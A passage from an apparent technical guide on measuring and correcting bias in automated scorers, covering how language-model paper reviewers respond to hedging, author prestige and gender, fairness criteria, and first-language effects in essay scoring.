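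After counting the features, the developer measures how each one correlates with the score, the label and the scorer's errors, using papers that were not used in the search. If 100 features are tested and none matters, about five will still pass a 5% significance test, so a threshold of 0.05/100, or 0.0005, is safer. Features that correlate strongly with the score should stay on the list even if they don't correlate with the errors, because polish shows this pattern in case A.

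An editor changes the remaining features one at a time in real papers, while a specialist checks that the research stays the same. If the score changes, the scorer responds to that edit, whatever else the feature correlates with in ordinary papers.

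## Changing the style or the author's name while the content stays fixed

In a counterfactual test, a scorer rates two versions of the same paper that differ in only one property. A consistent difference between the ratings must come from that property.

In case A of the running example, the scorer computes 0.43M + 0.29S. If an editor raises a paper's polish by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, the score rises by 0.29. The scores of different papers one standard deviation apart in polish differ by more, 0.50 on average, because polished papers also tend to have a higher M. Their scores would differ by 0.25 on average even with a scorer that computes 0.5M and ignores polish, for which the counterfactual test would correctly give zero.

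The procedure has six steps:

1. Choose one property and define it precisely, for example "no spelling errors" instead of "better English".
2. Pick the papers before seeing their scores, and make two versions of each.
3. Check that the property changed and that nothing else did.
4. Score each version separately, several times if the scorer's output varies.
5. Compare the two scores within each paper, then combine the results across papers.
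6. Apply the acceptance threshold to both versions and count the decisions that change in each direction.

Swapping an author's name is quick and leaves the research unchanged, so nobody needs to check the content afterward. Changing the style is harder because it means rewriting sentences throughout the paper, including some that state its claims, and the rewrite may alter those claims.

### A test of style on 504 papers

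Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, ran the test on twelve accepted and twelve rejected ICLR 2026 submissions from each of 21 subject areas. Claude Opus 5, a language model from Anthropic, rewrote every paper in four ways. The "native" version used a wider vocabulary and more varied sentences, and the "non-native" version used a narrower range of both, without grammatical errors. The confident version had fewer hedges, such as "may" and "suggests", and more boosters, such as "clearly" and "demonstrates". The cautious version had more hedges and fewer boosters. The instructions prohibited changing claims, numbers, citations or technical terms.

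Six language model reviewers then rated each version from 1 to 10 without seeing the others. They saw no author names, figures or appendices. The researchers counted a rating above 4.5 as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Native / non-native version scored higher | Confident / cautious version scored higher | Only the confident / only the cautious version passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% | 5.6% / 1.0% |
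| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% | 21.0% / 2.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% | 15.1% / 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% | 0.2% / 0.0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% | 19.6% / 7.9% |

No difference between the native and non-native versions was statistically significant. All six reviewers gave the confident version the higher score significantly more often, by a factor of 1.3 (Gemini) to 7.0 (Claude).

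The researchers used a sign test. With Claude, about 202 of the 504 papers scored higher in the confident version, about 30 scored higher in the cautious one, and the rest tied. The test drops the ties, which leaves 232 papers. If confidence made no difference, the confident version would score higher for about half of these, or 116, with a standard deviation of √232/2, or 7.6. The actual count of 202 is more than 11 standard deviations above that. Gemini's split was about 181 to 136, which is 2.5 standard deviations from even and would happen by chance about 1% of the time.

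A sign test ignores the size of the differences. Claude's average was 4.6 for the confident versions and 4.2 for the cautious ones, a much less striking contrast than 7.0 to 1. Many of Claude's decisions differed between versions because both averages were close to the threshold of 4.5. Gemma's averages were 7.2 and 6.7, so almost every paper passed in both versions. With a threshold near 7, many of Gemma's decisions would probably have differed, and few of Claude's.

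Some decisions also change by chance. When the researchers had each reviewer rate the same ten papers ten times, the standard deviation of a paper's scores was about 0.5 for four of the reviewers, 0.85 for GLM and 1.24 for Gemini. Gemini's decisions differed between the native and non-native versions of 22% of papers, but the changes were split almost evenly between the two directions (11.1% to 10.9%), as random variation would produce. The 15.1% in the table is therefore a poor estimate of how many papers confident wording saves from rejection. Subtracting the changes in the other direction gives 5.0 percentage points for Gemini, 11.7 for GLM and 18.2 for Claude.

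GPT-5.5 is a possible exception to the result on language. It accepted 6.2% of papers (about 31) only in the native version and 3.0% (about 15) only in the non-native version. If it favored neither version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3% of the time. One such result among six reviewers is not surprising, but the test is worth repeating on new papers.

A test needs more papers when the model's scores are noisier. If repeated scores have a standard deviation of 0.49, as Claude's did, a developer needs about 380 papers to have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.1 points at the 5% level. With Gemini's standard deviation of 1.24, the developer needs about 2,400 papers, or about 480 if they average five reviews of each version.

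Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest preference ratio for confident wording, and its ratings were also the closest to those of human reviewers. Its agreement with them was 0.882, where 1 means identical ratings, compared with 0.835 between one human and the others. Reviewers whose ratings stay near the middle tend to score higher on this measure. Even so, a developer who chose a reviewer by its agreement with people would have chosen Claude Sonnet 4.6.

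### Whether the test could have found a language bias

If a test finds no difference in scores, the scorer may ignore the property, or the edit may have been too slight to notice. Researchers can use a positive control to help distinguish the two, by deliberately creating the effect and checking that the test finds it. For example, Macharla Vasu and colleagues told the reviewers to give "substantial weight" to linguistic style and repeated the language test on 126 papers.

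With GPT-5.5, the native version now scored higher 6.8 times as often as the non-native one, up from 1.2 times under the normal instructions. The ratio rose from 0.8 to 4.3 for Claude, from 1.1 to 2.2 for Gemini, and from 1.6 to 2.9 for Gemma. These four ratios are significant, but those for Qwen (1.7) and GLM (1.0) are not. Qwen and GLM may have ignored the instruction or been unable to detect the difference in style, so their original results are weak evidence that they have no language bias. For the other four reviewers, the control rules out a large bias, but the test could still have missed a small one.

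The rewrites also cover only part of what people mean by non-native English. Every version was fluent and free of errors, whereas the small experiment on human readers by Politzer-Ahles and colleagues used clearly non-standard English. A reviewer could be indifferent to a narrower vocabulary and still mark down a paper for missing articles. Claude Opus 5 imitated the "non-native" style by following instructions that the researchers drew from linguistic studies, and real non-native authors may write differently.

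The separate scores for each criterion suggest that most reviewers detected the difference. Four of the six gave native versions a higher score for clarity somewhat more often (1.3 to 2.1 times), but their scores for soundness, significance and evidence hardly changed. That is appropriate if clarity is one of the criteria. Confident wording, by contrast, raised all six reviewers' scores for soundness, significance and evidence.

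Another test compared a confident non-native version of each of 126 papers with a cautious native version. All six reviewers scored the confident non-native version higher more often than the cautious native one, and the difference was significant for four of them. Claude scored the confident non-native version higher for 24% of papers and the cautious native version higher for 4%.

### Whether hedging changes the claim

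One objection is that hedges are part of a paper's content. "The method improves accuracy" and "the method may improve accuracy" are different claims, and a reviewer can reasonably value them differently.

The examples in *Style over Substance?* partly support the objection. Macharla Vasu and colleagues put their own introduction through the rewriting process. The original describes changing a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". In the cautious version, this became "while seeking to preserve" it, and "we therefore evaluate" became "we therefore attempt to assess". A reader could fairly conclude from the cautious version that the researchers are less sure their method worked.

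The researchers checked the rewrites with AlignScore, which estimates, from 0 to 1, how well one text supports the claims in another. The confident versions scored 0.965 against the originals and the cautious ones 0.895, the lowest of the four. When they deleted hedges and boosters before comparing the texts, the cautious versions rose to 0.935 and the confident ones stayed at 0.965. So these words account for 0.040 of the 0.070 gap, and other changes account for the rest.

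The researchers conclude that AlignScore is sensitive to hedges. That sensitivity may be appropriate, since "may improve" does not support "improves". Of their other two checks, one compared the wording of the versions and the other compared numerical summaries of their meaning. Both gave more than 0.99 for every rewrite, but adding "may" to a sentence would barely affect either measure, so the high scores do little to show that hedging left the content unchanged.

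Hedging can change a paper's content as well as its style, but the change in content probably explains only some of the drop in scores. If hedges weaken a paper's claims, the same experiments support those claims at least as well as before. A careful reviewer might then lower the score for significance but would have no reason to lower the score for evidence, yet all six reviewers lowered both. Hedges about what the study did are an exception, because "we attempt to assess" leaves room for doubt about whether the assessment succeeded.

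There is similar evidence from outside peer review. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) reports that every language model it tested as a judge, including GPT-4o, marked down text containing expressions of certainty or uncertainty, and penalized uncertainty more. A cleaner test on papers would have specialists list the claims in the original and restyled versions and drop any paper in which a claim had changed.

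Macharla Vasu and colleagues also tested which words mattered, using three of the reviewers. A program with a dictionary and simple rules inserted hedges into the confident versions, raising their frequency from 0.7 to 7.0 per 1,000 words. This lowered scores from all three reviewers. Claude scored the version without the added hedges higher for 39% of papers and the hedged version higher for 6%. Removing boosters significantly changed only Claude's scores, which fell.

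However, adding boosters to the cautious versions also lowered the scores from all three reviewers, whereas a simple preference for confidence would have raised them. A program that inserts words by rule probably writes some clumsy sentences, such as ones with "clearly" next to "may", and the reviewers may have penalised those. The same clumsiness could explain part of the drop after the program inserted hedges. Inserting neutral words at the same rate would have shown how large that part was.

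The two styles were not equally far from normal writing. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious ones 13.6. Average ratings show a similar imbalance:

| Reviewer | Original | Native | Non-native | Confident | Cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.3 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
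| Gemma 3 | 7.1 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The cautious version had the lowest average score with every reviewer, while the confident version scored about as well as the native and non-native ones. The confident version scored significantly higher than the original only with GPT-5.5 and Gemma, by about 0.1 points. These figures fit a penalty for heavy hedging better than the reward for confident rhetoric described in the abstract of *Style over Substance?*. Hedging every result could lower an author's score by up to about a point, but an author who writes with ordinary caution has little to gain from sounding bolder.

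### Separating the edit from the rewriting

In the same table, Gemini's average falls from 5.3 for the originals to 4.7 for three quite different rewrites, so something about the rewriting lowered the score whatever the style. One possible cause is an instruction to delete every reference to an appendix, since Konan and colleagues found that such references correlate with acceptance. A developer who compared only the originals with the cautious versions would have blamed hedging for the whole drop from 5.3 to 4.5.

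Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for this problem in tests of reward models. They rewrite each answer twice. If an answer y has the property in question, a language model first removes the property, producing y′, and then puts it back, producing y″. The effect of the property on the reward R is then

R(y″) − R(y′)

instead of R(y) − R(y′). Both y′ and y″ have been through the rewriting model, so any tidying it does affects both and cancels out. For answers that lack the property at first, the model adds it and then removes it, and the subtraction runs the other way.

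Researchers tested the double-rewrite method on a case where they knew the answer. They measured the effect of starting a film review with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel, and GPT-4o, which did the rewriting, corrected them without being asked. One misspelt review had a reward of −7.6. Rewritten to start with a consonant, it had −5.6, and rewritten again to start with a vowel, it still had −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowers the reward by 2.0 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives zero. Across all the reviews, the error of the single-rewrite estimate grew as the researchers added more typing errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

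The method depends on two assumptions. First, the accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewriting, so the model must correct as many errors when adding the property as when removing it. Second, the effects of those changes and of the property on the score must add together without interacting. Reber and colleagues prove that under these assumptions, and with a bounded reward, the estimate is right on average and approaches the true effect as the number of answers grows.

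They then applied it to several leading reward models. The estimated effect of length was much smaller than the difference in reward between long and short answers. They suggest that the reported "length bias" in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing different answers. The correction is also cheap, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

Macharla Vasu and colleagues compare two rewrites with each other, which gives much of the same benefit as rewriting twice. The rewriting model changed more sentences in the cautious versions, leaving 72% untouched compared with 80% in the confident ones. This is unlikely to explain the cautious versions' lower scores, because the model left only 57% of sentences untouched in the native versions, which still scored about as well as the confident ones.

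### Changing the author's name and institution

Before the work on style, an overlapping group of researchers tested identity cues in *Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues, 2026). They took 252 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, and gave each one an invented author. Nine language models rated every paper with its author at each of sixteen universities. Eight of the universities were highly ranked, such as MIT and Tsinghua, and eight were lower-ranked, such as Savannah State and the University of Lagos.

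All nine models more often gave the higher rating to the version from the stronger university, though most pairs tied. For accepted papers, that version was rated higher in 25.2% of pairs and lower in 7.4% with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, compared with 15.3% and 6.2% with GPT-4o Mini, and 1.7% and 1.1% with Llama 3.1 70B. Some reviews mentioned the affiliation openly, including one with the remark "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign".

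The researchers also calculated "soft ratings" for seven of the models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible rating before it outputs one, and the soft rating is the average of the ratings from 1 to 10, weighted by those probabilities. With Ministral 8B, the stronger university won 4.3% of comparisons on ordinary ratings and 68.6% on soft ratings. The researchers interpret this as a hidden bias that later training has masked. A simpler explanation is that whole-number ratings round off small differences. Soft ratings have two decimal places, so a difference of 0.01 counts as a win. The 68.6% therefore shows that the difference usually favors the stronger university, but not that it is large.

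To count changed decisions, the researchers set each model's acceptance threshold using ICLR's acceptance rate of 31.7% and the model's ratings of the papers without an author. With Gemini, adding an author from a weaker university turned 17.5% of accepted papers into rejections, while adding one from a stronger university did so for 10.3%. Much of the change therefore comes from adding any author at all, or from chance. Across the four models with reported decisions, adding an author from a weaker university rather than a stronger one led to rejections of 4 to 7 percentage points more of the accepted papers and acceptances of 2 to 6 points fewer of the rejected papers.

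An author's publication record and seniority had larger effects. Every model favored an author with 100 publications at leading venues over one with none more often than the reverse, which was rare. Some models, including GPT-4o Mini, rated more than a quarter of the accepted papers higher when the author was described as a senior researcher rather than an undergraduate.

The affiliation result mixes the effect of prestige with that of authors' names, because the researchers matched the names to the university's country. Four of the eight weaker universities, but none of the stronger ones, are in Vietnam, Zimbabwe, Ethiopia and Nigeria. A model that marked down papers with African or Vietnamese names would produce some of the same gap.

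Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, avoided this problem by comparing Harvard and Stanford each with a less prestigious public university in the same state. They used one model, GPT-4o-mini, and ten papers published in the journal *PNAS*. They paired each paper with every combination of 40 names and the four universities, then asked the model five questions about each version, 50 times per question. Including a small set of anonymous versions, this produced 402,500 responses.

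The less prestigious universities lowered the model's quality scores by 1.0% when it acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. They raised the reviewer's rejection rate from 6.7% to 7.2% and left the editor's almost unchanged. Showing any author's name reduced the reviewer's rejections by 1.7 percentage points compared with an anonymous paper, a larger effect than prestige had. But there were only 50 anonymous responses per paper for each question, and with ten papers, one or two borderline ones could account for most of the reduction. Few of the papers were close to rejection, since all ten were good enough for *PNAS*. Howell and colleagues expect larger effects on weaker papers.

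### Disagreements between the studies

The two studies conflict on gender, even for the same model. In *Prestige over merit*, women did worse relative to men at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford, by 0.6% in the reviewer's quality scores and 1.6 percentage points in rejections. This result remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple tests, which with twenty tests requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on.

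*Justice in Judgment* found that GPT-4o Mini slightly favoured women, and that the gap was no smaller at the less prestigious institution. Accepted papers attributed to the University of Gondar in Ethiopia scored higher under a woman's name in 12.3% of comparisons and under a man's in 9.7%. For those attributed to MIT, the figures were 10.0% and 7.8%. Mistral Small favoured women for both accepted and rejected papers at both universities, while Gemini favoured men in two of these four cases and was almost even in the other two.

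The studies used different papers, prompts and rating scales, and names such as Mary Smith are unusual for an Ethiopian university. Any of these could reverse an effect this small. A developer can't infer the direction of gender bias from either study and has to test the model and prompt they plan to use.

Some studies have found no effect of prestige. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two openly available models on 165 submissions to ICLR 2026, with three reviews of each version. One model's average score was 7.44 with a prestigious affiliation and 7.38 with a modest one, and the other's was 7.13 and 7.08. Alharbi concludes that identity had no influence, but these differences are 0.8% and 0.7% of the score, about the same size as the penalties that *Prestige over merit* detected using hundreds of thousands of responses.

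The two models' scores also barely changed with paper quality. Given only the text, the models gave average scores of 7.0 to 7.2 to groups of papers that human reviewers had rated from 3.4 to 6.8. A scorer that gives nearly everything a 7 will pass almost any counterfactual test, so the test is informative only if the scorer gives good papers higher scores than bad ones.

The choice of statistical test can hide an effect too. Shen, Wang and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Peer Review in Transplantation Research*, had five models assign 200 papers to journal tiers with a prestigious affiliation, a less prestigious one and none. They found no significant bias, although two models came close (p = 0.054 and 0.08). Their chi-square test treated the versions as unrelated papers. Suppose a prestigious affiliation moves 12 of the 200 papers into the upper tiers and 2 out,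 raising the total there from 95 to 105. A chi-square test comparing those totals gives a p-value of about 0.3, while a sign test on the 14 papers that moved gives 0.01.

Selecting papers by their scores can create a spurious effect. Sajeva and Merialdo (2026), in *Robustness and authorship bias of large language models in scientific abstracts scoring*, attached invented CVs or famous names to abstracts and found that weak CVs lowered scores more consistently than strong CVs or fame raised them. To avoid scores already at the limit of the scale, they looked for increases among the lowest-scoring tenth of abstracts and decreases among the highest-scoring tenth. But almost any change to a prompt raises some scores and lowers others, so the lowest scores will tend to rise and the highest to fall, even if the CV is irrelevant.

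Small preferences matter more when a model has to choose between papers. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) reports that eight models changed 39.2% of their recommendations when only information about authority changed, and that venue prestige mattered more than the authors' institution. The models saw titles and abstracts, and full papers might have given them more information.

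### Hiding the author from the scorer

ICLR uses double-blind review, so its reviewers don't see who wrote a paper. The results on names and universities therefore apply directly to journals that show reviewers this information, and to anyone who gives a language model a published paper or a preprint. Blinding is easier to enforce for a program than for a person, because a developer can delete the names from the file and the program can't look them up elsewhere. Blinding doesn't stop hedging from affecting scores, since the reviewers in *Style over Substance?* read anonymous papers.

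Deleting the names may not hide who wrote a paper if the model recognises the work. GPT-4o-mini correctly named the writers of six of the ten papers in *Prestige over merit*, although the journal had published them after the model's training data ended. Preprints and press coverage had appeared earlier. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until the model could no longer identify any author.

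A model may also be able to guess who wrote a paper it has never seen. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-72B, given a title, an abstract and five possible authors, picked the right one 42% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, which is a more useful comparison than the 11% scored by twenty graduate researchers. The result also depends on the candidates. When the wrong names came from a source that matched research topics more closely, the model's shortlist had 2.78 names on average and included the true author about 51% of the time. A random shortlist of that size would include the true author 56% of the time.

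These experiments measure whether a model can identify an author when asked, not whether its guess affects the score of an anonymous paper. That effect is hard to test because the clues to authorship are in the research itself. A developer can at least ask the scorer's underlying model who wrote each paper in a sample of anonymised submissions. If the model is often right, the developer should report results separately for the papers it recognises.

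## When a difference between groups is unfair

Deleting authors' names stops a scorer from reacting to them, but the scorer can still disadvantage a group by rewarding something the group has less of. Whether that is unfair depends on what the scorer rewards and how one defines fairness. In the running example, the disadvantage can be large even when the group's work is as good as everyone else's.

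### A group the scorer never sees

Suppose a small group of authors writes papers that match the majority's in quality but average one standard deviation lower in polish. They may write in a second language or have no colleague to proofread. Within the group, polish correlates with quality as strongly as it does in the majority. The group is too small to affect the scorer's weights or the cutoff, which 25% of the majority's papers pass.

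In a normal distribution, the top 25% starts 0.674 standard deviations above the mean. A scorer that gives polish a weight of b lowers the group's average score by b. If σ is the standard deviation of the scores, the group is b/σ standard deviations behind, and the scorer accepts this share of its papers:

1 − Φ(0.674 + b/σ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. In case B, reviewers see quality exactly and rate papers at 0.8Q + 0.2S, so their ratings have a variance of 0.8² + 0.2² + 2(0.8)(0.2)(0.5) = 0.84. The scores of a model that computes aM + bS have a variance of 2a² + b² + ab, because M has a variance of 2 and a covariance of 0.5 with polish.

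| Who scores the papers | Weight on polish (b) | Standard deviation (σ) | Group's disadvantage (b/σ) | Share of the group accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model using M alone | 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 25% |
| Case B reviewers | 0.20 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 19% |
| Model trained on case A labels | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.38 | 15% |
| Model trained on case B labels | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 11% |

The case A model accepts only 15% of the group's papers, although its labels contain no bias. It treats low polish as evidence of low quality, which is reasonable for the majority but wrong for this group. The case B model does the same and also copies the reviewers' bias, so it accepts little more than half as many of the group's papers as the reviewers do.

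A stricter cutoff makes the disparity worse. If the venue took only the top 5% of the majority, the case B model would accept 1.3% of the group.

### Four criteria

**Equal acceptance rates** means that the scorer accepts the same share of each group. Of the models in the table, only the one using M alone meets this criterion. A lottery would meet it too, so meeting it doesn't show that a scorer selects good work.

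**Equal acceptance at equal quality** means that equally good papers have the same chance of acceptance whichever group they come from. The case A model gives a majority paper of quality 1 a 55% chance and a group paper of the same quality a 33% chance.

**Equal quality at equal score** means that papers with the same score have the same average quality in every group. Among papers that the case A model scores at 0.5, the average quality is 0.5 for the majority and 0.79 for the group, because low polish reduced the group's scores by 0.29 without affecting quality.

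**Counterfactual fairness** means that a paper would have received the same score if its author had belonged to the other group, including the effects of everything else that membership would have changed. If membership lowers polish by one standard deviation and changes nothing else, the case A model fails this test by 0.29 and the case B model by 0.43. Swapping the name on a paper is a narrower test because it leaves the polish unchanged. A scorer that isn't given names will always pass the name test but may still fail the counterfactual one.

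| Who scores the papers | Chance for a majority paper of quality 1 | Chance for a group paper of quality 1 | Extra quality of group papers at the same score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model using M alone | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| Case B reviewers | 95% | 68% | 0.21 |
| Model trained on case A labels | 55% | 33% | 0.29 |
| Model trained on case B labels | 54% | 23% | 0.42 |

### When the criteria conflict

The model using M alone meets all four criteria because the two groups are equal in quality. Now suppose one group's average quality is −0.5 instead of 0, perhaps because its authors have less money for experiments. The same model accepts 15% of that group's papers. A paper of quality 1 still has a 52% chance of acceptance whichever group it comes from, but at the same score, that group's papers are now 0.25 worse on average. This is because M is half noise, so the best estimate of a paper's quality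 lies halfway between M and its group's average.

A developer can fix any one of the first three criteria by adjusting the group's scores, at the expense of the other two:

| Criterion the developer enforces | Share of the group accepted | Chance for a group paper of quality 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal acceptance rates | 25% | 71% |
| Equal acceptance at equal quality | 15% | 52% |
| Equal quality at equal score | 8% | 32% |

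A perfect measure of quality would reconcile the criteria in the second and third rows with each other, but not with the one in the first. Counterfactual fairness depends on why the group's papers are of lower quality. If group membership caused the whole difference, for instance because the group received less funding, counterfactual fairness leads to the same correction as equal acceptance rates. In the funding example, the scorer would be rating the paper that the authors could have written with more money, and many editors would refuse to do that.

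The same conflict arises in real scoring programs. Loukina, Madnani and Zechner (2019), in *The many dimensions of algorithmic fairness in educational applications*, studied a program that marks spoken English, using 4,452 test-takers with six native languages. With one model for everyone, native language explained 1.7% of the variance in the program's errors overall, and 6.2% after they controlled for the human mark. Training a separate model for each language made the overall difference statistically insignificant but raised the 6.2% to 13.5%. Each separate model pulled its speakers' scores towards their group's average, so equally proficient speakers of different native languages got different marks.

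### Using human labels in place of quality

In practice, developers have to apply these criteria with human labels in place of Q. If the labels are biased, a biased scorer can meet the criteria and a fair one can fail them.

A model that copied the case B reviewers exactly would give every paper in both groups a score equal to its label, so comparing its scores with the labels would reveal no fault. Yet it would accept 19% of the group's papers when 25% deserve acceptance. The model using M alone treats the group fairly, but it looks biased in the group's favour when compared with the labels. At any given label, the group's papers are 0.21 better than the majority's because the reviewers marked the group's papers down for polish, and M reflects this difference.

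Test developers usually compare machine and human marks with a standardised mean difference. They convert each set of marks to standard deviations from its own overall mean, subtract the human value from the machine value for each test-taker, and average the result within each group. Under a common rule, they should investigate further if a group's average is beyond ±0.1.

In the running example, the case B reviewers put the group at −0.22 and the model trained on their labels puts it at −0.57. The difference is −0.35, so the test rightly flags the model. The exact copy has a difference of zero and passes. The model using M alone puts the group at zero, a difference of +0.22, so the test flags it for favouring the group.

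The statistic can also flag a scorer that ignores group membership, even when the labels are sound. Loukina and colleagues simulated such a scorer by adding random noise to the human marks, so that the simulated scores correlated with the human marks at 0.83. The standardised difference was −0.13 for German speakers and +0.11 for Japanese speakers. Such a scorer pulls everyone towards the overall average. If a group's human marks average h standard deviations above the mean and the correlation is r, its standardised difference will be −(1 − r)h. German speakers averaged 0.78 standard deviations above the mean, which gives −0.17 × 0.78 = −0.13. The remedy is a more accurate scorer, and developers would gain nothing by looking for something peculiar about German speech.

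### Noise in the human marks

Comparing people who have the same human mark avoids that problem but introduces another, because human marks contain random error. A mark of 3 is more likely to be too low for a German speaker, whose group averaged 3.35 on the four-point scale, than for a Japanese speaker, whose group averaged 2.29. A program that measured proficiency well and ignored language would therefore give the German speaker a higher score.

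The size of this effect follows from figures that Loukina and colleagues report. Two human raters' marks correlated at 0.66, and the program's scores correlated with human marks at 0.71. These correlations and the spread of the marks imply that one rating has a reliability of about 0.58 within a language group, and that the program's score rises by about 0.76 for each point of true proficiency. When speakers from two groups have equal human marks, the expected difference between their program scores is therefore 0.76 × (1 − 0.58), or 0.32, times the difference between the groups' average marks. The table compares each group with Spanish speakers, who averaged 2.92.

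| Native language | Average human mark | Reported difference at equal human marks | Difference expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 3.35 | +0.16 | +0.14 |
| Arabic | 2.74 | Not significant | −0.06 |
| Korean | 2.63 | −0.11 | −0.09 |
| Chinese | 2.60 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Japanese | 2.29 | −0.33 | −0.20 |

Noise in the human marks could explain nearly all of the pattern except for 0.13 points of the Japanese result, or about 0.17 standard deviations. Japanese speakers were also the only group that the standardised difference flagged for this program, at −0.26. The calculation treats the human raters as unbiased, as Loukina and colleagues do, so it cannot rule out a bias that the program learned from the raters.

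### Essays by second-language writers

ETS has long compared e-rater's marks with human raters' marks across groups. *Comparison of Human and Machine Scoring of Essays* (Bridgeman, Trapani and Attali, 2012) examined differences by gender, ethnicity and country. On the GRE, e-rater's average marks differed notably from human raters' for some demographic groups. These differences stayed out of the final results because ETS used e-rater only to check the human mark, with another reading when the two disagreed by too much.

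E-rater could produce such gaps without responding to ethnicity or nationality, by rewarding different qualities than human raters do. *An exploratory study of the construct measured by automated writing scores* (Barkaoui and Woodworth, 2023) cites evidence that e-rater is more lenient than human raters on language errors, overvalues organisation and development, and sometimes undervalues content. This would favour students who have practised writing long, conventionally structured essays, even if their English contains many errors, over students with good ideas and a looser structure.

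Language models show differences too. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained Google's Gemma 3 on 480 essays and tested it on 12,100 others from TOEFL, ETS's English test for learners. The test set had 1,100 essays by speakers of each of eleven first languages. Its human marks were only low, medium or high, so Gayed measured how far each language group's scores were, on average, from the mean for essays in the same band.

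| First language | Offset in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| German | +0.55 |
| French | +0.32 |
| Hindi | +0.29 |
| Spanish | +0.11 |
| Italian | −0.01 |
| Turkish | −0.01 |
| Telugu | −0.10 |
| Chinese | −0.23 |
| Arabic | −0.24 |
| Japanese | −0.34 |
| Korean | −0.34 |

The order of the languages was almost the same in all three bands. Among essays that human raters had placed in the high band, the model did the same for 86% of those by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The mix of languages in the training set does not explain these differences, since Korean and Spanish speakers had written similar numbers of training essays (56 and 52) but their offsets have opposite signs.

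Gayed gives two possible explanations. The model's scores may be affected by phrasing or structure that comes from a writer's first language, or the bands may be too coarse, so that German speakers in the high band are mostly near its top and Japanese speakers near its bottom. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band and 17% of the Japanese speakers', so the two groups probably also differ within the bands.

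By a rough calculation, the coarse bands and noisy human marks could together explain about half of the reported offsets. The calculation assumes that marks within each language group are normally distributed, that the human marks have a reliability of 0.85, and that the model's scores correlate with them at 0.8. Under these assumptions, a model with no language effect would still show offsets of about +0.27 for German, −0.21 for Japanese and −0.13 for Korean. The original marks would show how much of the offsets is due to the bands, but ETS has not published them for these essays. A second human reading of a sample would help estimate the effect of the noise.

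The German result is probably not unique to Gemma. Gayed reports that Liu, Qi and Lu (2025) tested a version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on essays from the same collection, written by speakers of four languages. The model gave all four groups higher scores than the human raters did, and the gap was largest for German speakers, at 0.29 standard deviations.

In *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, Fan and Yun (2026) trained two smaller language models, DeBERTa and RoBERTa, on 30,778 essays with marks rescaled from 0 to 1. Among essays that human raters had marked above 0.8, DeBERTa undermarked second-language writers by 0.10 relative to native speakers, and RoBERTa undermarked them by 0.20.

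Fan and Yun attribute the gap to a shortcut in which the models mistake complex sentences for errors. Different marking standards could also contribute, because about two-thirds of the second-language essays came from a separate collection written only by learners, where a mark of 0.85 may not represent the same standard as in the other collection. Random error in the marks could contribute too, because a very high mark is more likely to be due to luck in a group with a lower average. Neither possibility rules out bias in the models, but both make its size uncertain.

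### ChatGPT's scores and the first author's gender

*Does ChatGPT score research quality differently by gender?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) is the largest comparison of scores for research papers by gender with names hidden. Kousha and Thelwall used 89,744 articles from REF 2021, the British research assessment, and inferred the first author's gender from the first name. They gave ChatGPT only the title and abstract. Since its scores vary much less than human ones, they compared ranks instead of standard deviations. Within each of the 34 subject fields, they ranked the articles by ChatGPT's score and by the REF average of the author's department, then checked which gender's articles ranked higher by ChatGPT's score than by the department average.

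Articles with male first authors gained more in 23 fields, and those with female first authors gained more in 11. If the direction were random in each field, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time. The tests within individual fields are stronger evidence. The difference was statistically significant in 13 fields, when chance alone would produce one or two. Eleven of the 13 favoured men, and the other two, clinical medicine and area studies, favoured women. Most of the differences were small.

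ChatGPT did not see any names, so any real difference in its scores must come from something in the titles and abstracts. Complexity of style is an unlikely cause, because ChatGPT tends to give higher scores to complex abstracts, and abstracts by female first authors were more complex in 20 of the 34 fields.

Topic and method are more plausible explanations. In British publishing, women's articles outnumber men's by 19 to 1 in maternity and midwifery, while men's outnumber women's by 12.5 to 1 in geometry and topology. Smaller differences exist within fields, where women more often use interviews and other qualitative methods. Earlier studies found that ChatGPT gives higher scores to work with statistics, experiments or theory and lower scores to surveys. That would favour men on average. Whether it is unfair depends on whether the higher-scoring methods produce better research in that field,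 which cannot be determined from these data.
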